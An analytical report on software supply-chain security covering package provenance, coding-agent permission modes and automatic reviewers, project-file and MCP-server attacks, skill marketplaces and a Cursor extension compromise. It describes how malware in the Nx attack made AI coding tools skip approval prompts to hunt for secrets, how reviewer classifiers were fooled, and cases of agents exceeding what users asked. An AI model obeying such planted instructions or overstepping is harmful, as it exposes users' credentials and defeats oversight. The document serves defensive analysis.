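Provenance figures depend heavily on which packages researchers count. Santos-Grueiro found provenance in 57 of 111 popular npm packages and 29 of 112 random ones, and on PyPI in about 58 of 120 and 30 of 117. But the study included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, which leaves out most of a registry's packages. Solarin and colleagues counted every package whose latest release had provenance or a record of trusted publishing, which came to between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages in each of npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems.

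A developer who picks an actively maintained npm package has perhaps a one in four chance of getting one with provenance, and a better chance if the package is popular. Provenance will be much rarer in dependency trees that include small, finished packages nobody has updated in years, since their authors may have stopped publishing before provenance existed.

Optional provenance has mostly spread among projects that already tend to be better run and whose releases were already easier to verify. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 4,500 npm packages with provenance and 4,500 without it from their public source code, then compared the results with the published files. Without using the provenance records, they could match about 51% of the packages that had provenance and 27% of those that didn't. Using the records raised the 51% by only 1.5 percentage points.

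Provenance can stop an attack only if someone checks it before installing the package. npm doesn't do this during an ordinary install. The closest available measure of how many people check is the use of an optional pnpm setting, added in November 2025, that refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release. By late September 2026, Santos-Grueiro had found 4,516 public GitHub repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, that used the setting. The true number is higher because the search couldn't include private repositories. But public use is tiny next to npm's billions of weekly downloads.

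The setting can be annoying to use. With pnpm 10, it blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of these failures came from one release of semver, a package for comparing version numbers. In July 2023, a semver maintainer published a security fix for an old version by hand, without the provenance that newer releases had. pnpm blocked the fix and warned of a "possible package takeover." Of the 4,516 repositories, 1,172 had made an exception for semver.

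The setting would also have missed most attacks. Santos-Grueiro identified 1,654 established npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023. Only 289 (17.5%) had already published evidence that the setting could compare with the malicious release. Two large campaigns accounted for about half of the 289, so the share could easily have been much lower or higher.

Waiting did better than pnpm's provenance rule in a smaller test. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and included 41 malicious releases. The provenance rule would have caught 17 of the releases, and the attackers could have avoided detection in 15 of those by adding provenance. A strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40. The sample consists of well-known attacks, so these results probably overstate how well waiting works, but waiting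 works whether or not a package has ever had provenance.

Provenance is hard to spread because developers gain little by checking for it while most packages have none, and publishers gain little by producing it while few people check. Waiting periods don't have this problem, because a developer can benefit from using one without any help from publishers.

### The cost to volunteers and registry staff

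Some maintainers had good reasons not to adopt trusted publishing when npm launched it. They had to set it up by hand for each package, and many looked after hundreds, according to *publishing securely on npm*, guidance from the OpenJS Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Node.js and other JavaScript projects. At five minutes a package, 200 packages would have taken almost 17 hours. Small mistakes, such as wrong capitalization in a name, could also make a release fail with a confusing error.

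The foundation judged that trusted publishing wasn't ready for critical projects. It was right that adding trusted publishing to a package didn't by itself stop an attacker from publishing with a token, as the Axios attack later showed. Maintainers could turn token publishing off, but someone who took over a maintainer's account could turn it back on.

GitHub removed several of these obstacles over the next year. In February 2026, it let maintainers set up trusted publishing for many packages with one command (GitHub, *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). In April it added support for CircleCI, another automated build service. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026), trusted publishing then supported the build services used by a large majority of npm publishers. Until these changes, low adoption partly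 reflected how much unpaid work GitHub asked of maintainers.

Registries also need staff to enforce new rules. Microsoft's GitHub runs npm, while the nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI. According to Hopper, PyPI's only full-time safety employee in May 2026 was Mike Fiedler, who worked with a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters. In 2025 they handled more than 2,000 malware reports, or five to six a day.

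Mandatory two-factor login adds to this work, because people lose their phones and security keys. PyPI resolved 2,221 account recovery requests in 2025, slightly more than its malware reports, but doesn't say how many involved a lost second factor. Staff also handled more than 500 requests to take over or keep project names, and cut the time to a first response from nine months to less than a week.

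Despite its small staff, PyPI introduced trusted publishing 27 months before npm did. According to Sigstore, Google's open source security team and Trail of Bits, a security company, spent about a year helping PyPI with attestations. Changes to how uploads work have taken longer. A proposal to let package maintainers preview a release before publishing it has been under discussion since 2022, and Hopper expected it no earlier than 2027. npm has offered them staged publishing since May 2026.

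## What does a coding agent load and run without asking?

Most developers used the package protections that were on by default and skipped the ones they had to set up themselves. Coding agents also have defaults, and these determine which actions run without prior review.

### What runs by default

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. Codex uses both by default. Claude Code relies mainly on approvals, although users can turn on a sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, ranging from Manual through auto to bypass.

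| Product and mode | Runs without review | Who reviews the rest | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files | The user | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Claude Code, auto (the default) | Reading files and editing most files in the project | A second model | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Claude Code, bypass | Almost everything | Nobody | Off, but Anthropic tells people to use this mode only in an isolated machine or container |
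| Codex, default | Reading files, and editing and running commands in the project folder | The user | On, without network access |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same as the default | A second agent | On, without network access |
| Codex, full access | Everything | Nobody | Off |

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. By default, it blocks commands that download code from the web and immediately run it, send sensitive data to outside servers, or deploy software to real users. It allows Claude to install dependencies that the project already declares and to push code to most branches of the project's own repository. It also lets Claude read the file where many projects keep their keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to. Claude can read files outside the project too, and Claude Code asks about this only once, at the first such read.

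According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start in Manual mode when a script runs them with nobody present, and they block anything that would need approval. Companies can also forbid the riskiest modes of both products for all their developers.

### Installing a package under these defaults

Codex's default sandbox has no network access, so Codex normally has to ask to run `npm install` outside it. If the user or the reviewing agent agrees, the packages' code runs with all the user's permissions, without the sandbox that would have contained a malicious install script quite well. Users can avoid this by allowing network access inside the sandbox and limiting it to a few addresses, such as the registry's. A malicious script could still run, but it couldn't change files outside the sandbox or contact the attacker's server.

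The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's own machines installs dependencies in a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline. Any secrets the user has configured are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. A malicious package that ran code during setup would therefore have access to both the secrets and the network.

Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md file and the commands Claude wants to run. Anthropic withholds their results so that hostile text in a web page or file can't influence the classifier's decision. The classifier therefore judges `npm install` without knowing what the packages contain. Most people in Manual mode don't know either, so neither kind of review would have caught the malicious Axios release.

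Both products protect some settings files from the agent. Codex can't write to its own configuration folder or to the project's Git folder from inside the sandbox. Claude Code protects a longer list of files and sends any change to them to the user or the classifier. That list includes .npmrc, which holds npm's settings, but not package.json, where npm 12 keeps its approvals of install scripts. An agent in auto mode can presumably approve a package's install script by editing package.json, although the classifier would have that edit in its input when it reviewed the next install.

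### Project files that start programs

Some programs start without the model choosing to run them. A hook is a shell command that an agent runs automatically at a set point, such as when it finishes a task or edits a file. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends hooks for jobs like formatting code, because the model might not do them every time and a hook always runs. Projects can also list MCP servers for the agent to start. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that teams can share their permission settings by saving them in the repository.

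These features are convenient for a team working on its own code, but they also let a stranger's repository include commands for the user's computer to run. To guard against this, agents ask whether the user trusts the folder. Until the user says yes, Codex ignores the project's configuration file and hooks, and in some setups it can only read files.

Codex adds a second check for hooks by showing each new hook to the user and recording a hash of the definition the user approved. If even one character of the command changes, Codex stops running the hook until someone reviews it again (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks After GA*). This resembles npm 12's approval of one exact version, and it probably has the same weakness that Oricil pointed out in npm's system. If the hook starts a script elsewhere in the project and an attacker edits that script, the hook's definition stays the same, and so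 does its hash.

Other project files get less attention. Datadog Security Labs traced what mid-2026 versions of Codex and Claude Code do between the moment a user trusts a folder and the first request to the agent. Only hooks got a second review, and Codex started the local MCP servers in the project's settings without one. In Claude Code, a project's settings could make the program run a file from the repository in place of a standard tool before the user had typed anything. npm had closed a very similar hole in its handling of packages from Git repositories.

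The answer to the trust question also applies to files added later. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that Codex stores the answer under the folder's path. A developer who trusted a project in March therefore still trusts it in June, even after someone with a stolen account has added a new MCP server. This is like approving an npm package by name alone, which npm allows but doesn't do by default.

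Vendors have limited what project files can control. According to a changelog in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), Claude Code has ignored project settings that request bypass mode since September 1, 2026. It also ignores project settings that request auto mode. npm similarly doesn't let a dependency approve its own scripts.

Nesbitt, who blogs about package managers, describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, that made it load any plugin it found in a certain project folder without asking. Anyone who cloned a malicious repository and started OpenClaw in it would run the attacker's code.

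### The Miasma worm

In June 2026 attackers used these files to spread malware. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a commit to a JavaScript project called mantine-datatable. The commit was titled as a routine dependency update and used the author name that GitHub's automated builds use. It added a program that stole cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and posted them in public repositories the attackers had created. It also added five small settings files, each containing the same short command to start the program.

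SafeDep found seven kinds of settings file in the whole campaign:

- Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent)
- VS Code, the ordinary code editor
- npm, and the package managers Composer for PHP and Bundler for Ruby

Some of these tools run such a command when a developer installs dependencies or runs the tests. Others run it when someone opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after a single trust prompt that SafeDep says developers click through without reading. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories.

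The attackers didn't need to publish a package, so the registry's protections were no help. A lockfile doesn't cover the project's own files. A waiting period applies only to package versions, so a developer who pulls the latest code gets it at once. npm 12, released a month later, blocks dependencies' scripts, but these files belonged to the project itself. The main protection left was human review, and few people review settings files. The program itself was over four megabytes, too large for GitHub's code search to index, so a search could find only the small files that started it.

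The worm's list included both agents and package managers because both automatically read and act on certain files. To prevent this entirely, an agent's makers would have to remove project hooks, which teams use for good reasons.

### MCP servers without a fixed version

The start command in the settings file for a local MCP server published on npm is often npx, a program included with npm that downloads a package if necessary and runs it immediately. If the command specifies the latest version, npx checks the registry at each launch and runs the newest one. If the command gives no version, npx fetches the newest one the first time and normally reuses its saved copy, so two colleagues who set up the same server a week apart can be running different code.

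Suppose an attacker steals the npm account behind a popular MCP server and publishes a malicious version. The next morning, every developer whose settings specify the latest version runs it by opening their agent, without typing an install command or changing a file.

An MCP server run with npx is an unlocked dependency, and a riskier one than most. The project's lockfile doesn't apply, because npx installs the server outside the project unless the project already lists it as a dependency. Blocking install scripts achieves little, because npx runs the package anyway. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, while MCP servers, hooks and Claude's own file tools run outside it.

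Putting an exact version in the command helps, but it pins only the server itself. When npx first installs the server, npm still picks the newest acceptable version of each dependency. A server that used Axios with a caret range could have brought in the malicious release if someone first launched it during the three hours of the Axios attack. Adding the server to the project's own dependencies avoids this because the lockfile then records the whole dependency tree.

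Nesbitt describes the first known malicious MCP server in real use, an npm package that posed as a connector for the email service Postmark and secretly sent the attacker a copy of every email the agent sent. It did this during normal operation, so neither a user watching the installation nor a block on install scripts would have stopped it. Malicious skills and editor extensions work in much the same way.

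### The Nx compromise

Attackers had already found another use for coding agents in the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, when they published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects.

The malware ran from an install script and collected secrets in familiar ways. It also checked whether the victim had an AI coding tool, such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon's Q. If so, it started the tool with approval prompts switched off and gave it a plain-English prompt to search the computer for files likely to hold keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then posted what it found in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

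The AI tools gave the attackers a flexible search program that was already on the machine and that no malware scanner would flag. The tools gave them no new access, since the script already had the user's permissions. The attackers could use the tools this way because each had a mode that skipped permission prompts, and any program running as the user could select it. Claude Code now shows a warning the first time a person starts an interactive session in bypass mode and asks them to accept responsibility for what happens, but it shows no warning when a script starts it.

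Nesbitt, summarizing a list of agent risks from the software security nonprofit OWASP, writes that some victims' coding agents installed the poisoned release automatically and that nobody reviewed the install.

### From approving each action to automatic approval

Claude Code originally asked before it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

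A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic has better evidence in how the same users treat plans. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. (People also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the design.)

Many users had also switched the prompts off, wholly or in part. These are Anthropic's figures for mid-2026:

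- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or had told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The rules tended to be broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has the same effect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had approved every command beginning with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that started another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

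In a survey of 203 coding agent users, cited in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code said they still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

Sandboxing reduced the number of approval prompts while keeping limits on what agents could do. Anthropic's sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, according to Inventive HQ. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, so users had to approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access.

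The vendors then replaced the user for most of the remaining decisions, as some customers had already begun to do themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who built a hook that sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% of actions and referred sensitive ones to a person.

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, first for Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode Claude Code's default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and it has since extended this to every plan. Auto-review was still optional in June 2026.

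Both companies say that constant approval prompts make users less safe as well as slower. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frustrated users turn to full access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic makes the same argument and adds that its newest models can work for hours if nobody has to keep approving their actions. Both companies also have a commercial reason to reduce prompts, since customers want agents that finish long tasks. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

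### Are the automatic reviewers better than people?

Anthropic compared people with the classifier by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier had missed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

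The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they knew someone was evaluating them, although not for what. People might be more careful with their own computers. But these conditions don't easily explain the decline over a session, which supports Magee's worry that people click through approvals when there are too many.

Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

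The classifier still makes mistakes. In an Anthropic test, an early version let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asked Claude to "clean up" a code change hadn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Anthropic wrote that for people who carefully check every action, auto mode was "arguably a regression".

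Later that year Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, attacked an improved version of the classifier with cases designed to fool it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of constructed cases in which Codex overstepped, and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions were meant to make Codex run an attacker's code or leak data. It approves about 99% of requests. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer method in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user got three questions instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and they don't expect systems of this kind to offer firm guarantees.

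### How this compares with npm's install scripts

npm ran install scripts by default and told worried users to turn them off. Claude Code and Codex began with the cautious setting and let users turn it off, with a warning. The results were more alike than the starting points, because both approaches left the risk to individuals. Most npm users never turned scripts off. Many Claude Code users turned the prompts off, and the Nx malware could do so for anyone who hadn't.

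npm's maintainers and the agent makers then moved in opposite directions. npm 12 now asks before running something it used to run automatically, while Claude Code now runs, after a check, many things it used to ask about. Both moves can be right, because the number of questions is so different. Most projects will have only a handful of install scripts to approve, and a person can reasonably look at each one. A coding agent in Manual mode can ask dozens or hundreds of times a day.

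Auto mode and Auto-review attempt the kind of prediction that npm compared to the halting problem in 2016. They are good at it but not perfect, so an attacker who can try many times may eventually find a command that gets through. A sandbox doesn't depend on prediction, and is close to the confinement that Bruant proposed for npm that same year. Codex uses a sandbox by default and Claude Code offers one as an option, but strangers' code can still run outside it, through an approved install in Codex and through MCP servers and hooks in Claude Code.

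The way agents handle project files is the part of their design most like npm's old default. These files start programs that the user hasn't chosen, and the usual safeguard is to ask the user one question about the whole folder. By contrast, each npm approval covers a single package and normally expires with its next version. Among the project files that Datadog Security Labs traced, only Codex's hooks had anything similar.

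## Are skill and extension marketplaces repeating the registries' early mistakes?

Developers choose most skills and editor extensions from marketplaces, as they choose packages from npm or PyPI, whereas project files come with a repository whether or not the developer wants them. These marketplaces opened after attackers had spent years exploiting the registries, so their operators could have started with protections that the registries added late. The operators did start scanning early, but the skill marketplaces handle names and dependencies less well than npm did when it began.

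### Who can publish a skill

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared three skill marketplaces as they stood in March 2026:

| Marketplace | Skills listed | Where the files are | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, mainly for the agent OpenClaw | 18,412 | On ClawHub | Reviews uploads; scans with VirusTotal and a language model |
| Skills.sh | 86,800 | In the authors' own repositories | Scans with several outside tools |
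| SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | In the authors' own repositories | Moderates submissions; scans with more than 50 rules |

Skills.sh is about as open as npm. SkillsMP, a fourth marketplace, is more open because it lists public skill files it finds on GitHub, so a person can become a publisher there without submitting anything. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory are stricter than npm, which in 2016 rejected reviewing packages by hand as too expensive.

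Even so, the security company Koi reported 341 malicious skills aimed at OpenClaw users, and Holzbauer and colleagues write that marketplaces turned to automatic scanning after reports of this kind. Protection followed the attacks, as it usually did with packages, but the gap was much shorter. All three marketplaces were scanning by March 2026, when the skill format was less than a year old. npm opened in 2010 and, according to Guo and colleagues, still didn't require a scan before publication when they tested malware detectors.

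### Names and versions

In the largest measurement of skills so far, Jia and colleagues downloaded 1,434,046 of the 1,640,440 skills that SkillsMP listed on June 6, 2026.

They found that 58.73% of the skills shared a name with at least one other skill. For 99.31% of the shared names, the files had different contents, so copying doesn't explain the overlap. If a colleague recommends a skill called code-review, a developer who searches for that name may find dozens of unrelated skills by different people and have to guess which one the colleague meant.

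On npm, each name belongs to one package, so an attacker imitating canvas has to register something like canvsa and wait for typing errors. The author of a malicious skill can just copy a popular skill's name. A skill's full address (its repository and folder) is still unique, so a carefully designed tool could rely on that. The count also weights unused and popular skills equally, so 58.73% probably overstates how often developers run into confusing names.

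Extension marketplaces have had a different naming problem. Cursor, Windsurf and several other AI code editors are modified versions of Microsoft's VS Code. They inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions but get their extensions from Open VSX, an open registry. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, Koi found that some of the recommended extensions didn't exist on Open VSX. An attacker could have registered one of the missing names, and the editors would then have recommended the attacker's extension.

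Versioning is also worse than on npm. Only 20.12% of the skills stated a version number. Without one, a developer can't tell a colleague which release to avoid, and a team can't time a waiting period from a release.

### Dependencies written in prose

Only 1.40% of the skills had a metadata field that could list dependencies, but 36.60% had at least one dependency: 15.48% directly needed a package, 22.25% used an outside service and 8.92% used another skill. Most dependencies appear only in the instructions or scripts.

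Jia and colleagues therefore had to write a program that searches a skill's metadata, instructions and scripts for evidence of other skills and packages it needs. An install command counts as firm evidence. A package name in ordinary text counts only if the registry has a package with exactly that name and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. The program then looks up each skill and package it finds and searches it in the same way.

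To test the program, two researchers marked the dependencies in 500 skills by hand. The program found 98% of them, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct. The best of five existing tools for listing software dependencies found 18%. Those tools look for package lists, so they can't detect dependencies on skills or services.

Among unique pairs of a skill and a package it depends on, 71.87% of the npm pairs and 73.33% of the PyPI pairs came through another skill. For example, 1,495 skills directly required rimraf, an npm package that deletes folders, and another 5,160 got it through a skill they reused. One skill, windows-95-web-designer, named only three other skills and no packages, but those three led to 1,754 packages.

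That is an extreme case. The median skill had only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones. But reuse was more concentrated in a few popular skills than it is in popular npm packages, so an attacker who took over one of those skills could reach many users.

Dependencies described in prose also tend to lack versions. Axios was in the dependency trees of 3,413 skills, and 3,345 of those had it only as an indirect dependency. Jia and colleagues examined such cases by hand and traced the problem to install instructions that didn't specify a version. These skills are exposed to malicious releases, just as MCP servers that start without a fixed version are.

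### Listings that lead somewhere else

npm keeps its own copy of every version it publishes, so a package doesn't change when its author edits the source repository. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly keep links. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 of the listed skills were no longer where the marketplace pointed.

If a stranger takes over an abandoned GitHub name, a marketplace listing that links to it will lead to the stranger's skill but still show the original author's install count. The trusted publishing flaw that Bloom Security found also involved reused GitHub names. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that attackers could have hijacked, affecting 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

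This is only roughly one in a thousand listings. npm's solution, which ties a package to the repository's permanent ID number, should work for skills too.

Links also allow an author to change a skill after a marketplace has checked it. In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported on cloned skills that later became malicious. A scan on the day of listing would have found only a harmless copy. A linked skill can change without a new release number, date or hash. The Axios attacker used a similar trick, first publishing a clean version of plain-crypto-js, but the malicious version had to be a new npm release with all three.

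Malicious skills are also harder to remove than malicious packages, because people often share skills by copying the folder into their own repository. When npm takes down a package, nobody can install it from npm again. Marketplaces can delete their own listings of a skill, but they have no way to find and warn the people who have copies. Jia and colleagues cite a complaint that these copies lose the record of their source and version. They found copies of clawhub1, a skill that security researchers had already reported as malicious, in someone else's repository, where any other skill that used the collection could bring it in. They also found a skill that still referred to the malicious Postmark connector.

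### Why do estimates of malicious skills differ so much?

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious or have security flaws range from almost half to fewer than one in 600. The lowest comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted vulnerabilities instead in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, and Snyk counted both critical security flaws and flaws of any severity. Holzbauer and colleagues collected most of the other figures.

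| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's scanners | ClawHub's listings | Skills flagged | 46.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and Skills.sh | Any security flaw | 36.8% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Skills.sh's scanners | Skills.sh's listings | Skills flagged | 23.0% |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | A critical flaw | 13.4% |
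| SkillsDirectory's scanners | SkillsDirectory's listings | Skills flagged | 6.0% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious skills | 0.16% |

The figures differ mostly because people counted different things. Snyk's 36.8%, or 1,467 skills, includes skills with an API key left in the text or careless handling of passwords, but the headline of Snyk's report called all of them "malicious payloads". A skill whose author forgot to remove a key is badly made, but it isn't an attack on the person who installs it.

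The samples also differ in that 44.1% of skills on ClawHub include at least one script, compared with 11.8% to 15.7% on the other marketplaces and GitHub. Scripts give scanners more to flag, but attackers can also use them, so some of ClawHub's higher rate may be real.

Scanners also judge a skill without looking at the project it belongs to. A skill that reads cloud passwords and contacts a server looks alarming by itself but normal in the repository of a tool for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 flagged combinations of a skill and a GitHub repository and checked whether each skill's behavior fitted the project's documentation and code. They also considered the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 combinations, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. (This is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills.)

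Their method is good at clearing innocent skills, but attackers could get around it by writing documentation that matches a malicious skill, or by taking over an old and popular repository, as the Miasma attackers did when they added their program to mantine-datatable. The method also needs a GitHub repository, so it can't assess a skill that exists only on ClawHub, where some of the best-known malicious skills appeared.

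The 157 confirmed cases are a minimum, because a clever attack may not be confirmed. Still, the share of skills that are deliberately malicious is probably well under 1%. That is close to the result of the 37-day PyPI trial, which found that about 0.1% of new packages were malware.

### How useful are the scanners?

If 0.16% of skills are malicious and a scanner flags 23% of all skills, then about 143 of every 144 alarms are false, even if the scanner catches every malicious skill. The real figure will vary with the marketplace, but Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar ratio, with one suspicious case for every 192 the scanners flagged.

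Package scanners do much better. In Guo and colleagues' tests, IntelGuard wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless npm packages. The tests differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Skills are harder to scan because both normal and malicious skills tell an agent to run commands, install software and use the developer's accounts. Packj had the same problem with npm packages.

A warning that appears on a quarter or half of all skills does little to help someone choose one. Developers will learn to ignore it, much as they learned to approve Claude Code's permission prompts.

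Scanning one skill at a time also misses dangers in its dependencies. Jia and colleagues searched for six kinds of risky text, such as commands that download and run a remote program. Among skills that either contained such text or used another skill that did, 60% to 78%, depending on the kind, had it only in the other skill. A reviewer would still need to check these matches, since they aren't proven attacks and many will be harmless for the reasons above.

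### The Cursor marketplace incident

Cursor users can install an extension to use Anthropic's Claude Code inside the editor. Cursor takes its extensions from Open VSX and serves cached copies from its own servers. An extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user (Hall, 2026, *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*).

On October 29, 2026, attackers put tampered copies of the Claude Code extension in that cache, with the same identifier as Anthropic's real extension. The copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest from the anoni.net community, points out that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. A developer could therefore have received the malicious copy without doing anything. Cursor estimated that at most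 5,000 users were affected.

The malicious code ran when the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attackers the computer's name, the user's name and Git email address, and the names of the environment variables, but not their values. It then added the attackers' SSH key to the computer and tried to open a connection through which they could log in. A background script retried the connection about once a minute.

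The login would have failed on most computers because turning on remote access requires administrator rights, which an extension doesn't normally have, and because the attackers had made mistakes in their code. But the key and the background script remained after a user uninstalled the extension, so Cursor published scripts to remove them. It also advised affected users to replace any passwords and keys that the computer could access.

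The first explanations of the attack were wrong or incomplete. Hall's company, Phorion, discovered the backdoor, and its chief technology officer told Ars Technica that the attackers had published it through Anthropic's official account on Cursor's marketplace. An Anthropic employee replied that nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems. Cursor at first named only version 2.1.313 as affected and added 2.1.312 the next day.

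Cursor gave the cause on November 13, in Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. Cursor says Fireworks had exposed the key.
2. The key opened a store of data that Cursor shared with Fireworks. It contained records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who hadn't turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode.
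3. A few of those records included passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to get into some of the online tools Cursor's staff worked with, and found more credentials there.
4. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache.

Cursor removed the tampered copies, took the whole extension marketplace offline, checked every other extension and rebuilt the store. Open VSX never had the malware. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that Microsoft confirmed that npm and its own Visual Studio Marketplace never had it either.

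The protections that registries have added to maintainers' accounts in the last few years wouldn't have helped. The attack never went through Anthropic, so it would have worked whether or not Anthropic used two-factor login, trusted publishing and staged publishing. A waiting period might not have helped either. If the real version 2.1.312 had been public for more than a day, a rule based on its release date would have accepted the tampered copy.

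Comparing the hash of the editor's download with that of the genuine extension, which was still on Open VSX, would have exposed the tampered copy and let the editor reject it. npm's lockfiles already protect against swapped files this way. A signature could also have worked if the editor had checked it and the attacker couldn't reach the signing key. But if Cursor's own servers had signed whatever was in the cache, the tampered copies might have received valid signatures too.

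The marketplace also took about 11 hours to remove the malware, compared with three or four hours for the Axios and s1ngularity attacks on npm. One incident isn't enough to show that extension marketplaces are slower in general, but a company that runs its own copy of a registry becomes responsible for monitoring it.

Agent session records give attackers a new route, since package managers never produced comparable records. A session record can contain anything the user typed or the agent read, including the files where projects keep their keys.

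### Which protections have marketplaces adopted?

Open VSX now checks extensions before it publishes them. This goes further than npm does for ordinary releases, and it is a sensible defense against the kind of fake extensions Koi warned about. It did not protect Cursor's users in October, because the tampered copies never passed through Open VSX.

Marketplaces also verify some publishers. In Cursor's marketplace, the malicious copies appeared under Anthropic's account, which was marked as verified. Users could see from the mark whose extension it was supposed to be, much as TanStack's users could see from a valid provenance attestation which project had built the malicious packages.

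Lockfiles arrived sooner for skills than they did for packages. Vercel Labs, which runs Skills.sh, makes a command-line tool for installing and updating skills, and the tool records where each skill came from in a file called skills-lock.json. npm took two years to offer a lockfile and another five to write one automatically. The skills version isn't finished, though. Jia and colleagues cite a bug report that the tool's installation command, which Vercel labels experimental, dropped the folder name from the source address when reinstalling a skill. Without the folder name, the command can't reliably restore the same skill.

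Jia and colleagues propose going further by giving every skill a machine-readable list with separate entries for the skills, packages and services it needs, including their sources and versions. A command like `npm audit` would check the whole dependency chain and warn about known problems. Developers who reuse other people's skills would keep a lockfile recording exact versions and repositories.

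They also want package managers for skills to handle groups of skills that depend on each other. Reviewing or removing a single skill from such a group doesn't achieve much. Of the skills with dependencies, 30.41% have at least one such group in their dependency tree, and one collection about Bitcoin contains 140 skills that refer to one another.

The measurements suggest that authors will fill in such a list if their skills don't work without it. Over 99% of skills have a name and a description, which an agent needs to decide when to load the skill. License, version and dependency fields are much rarer, and a skill works just as well without them. If agents refused to install packages that a skill hadn't declared, authors would have to declare them for their skills to work. If the list stays optional, most authors will probably leave it out, as most Python authors did with PGP signatures.

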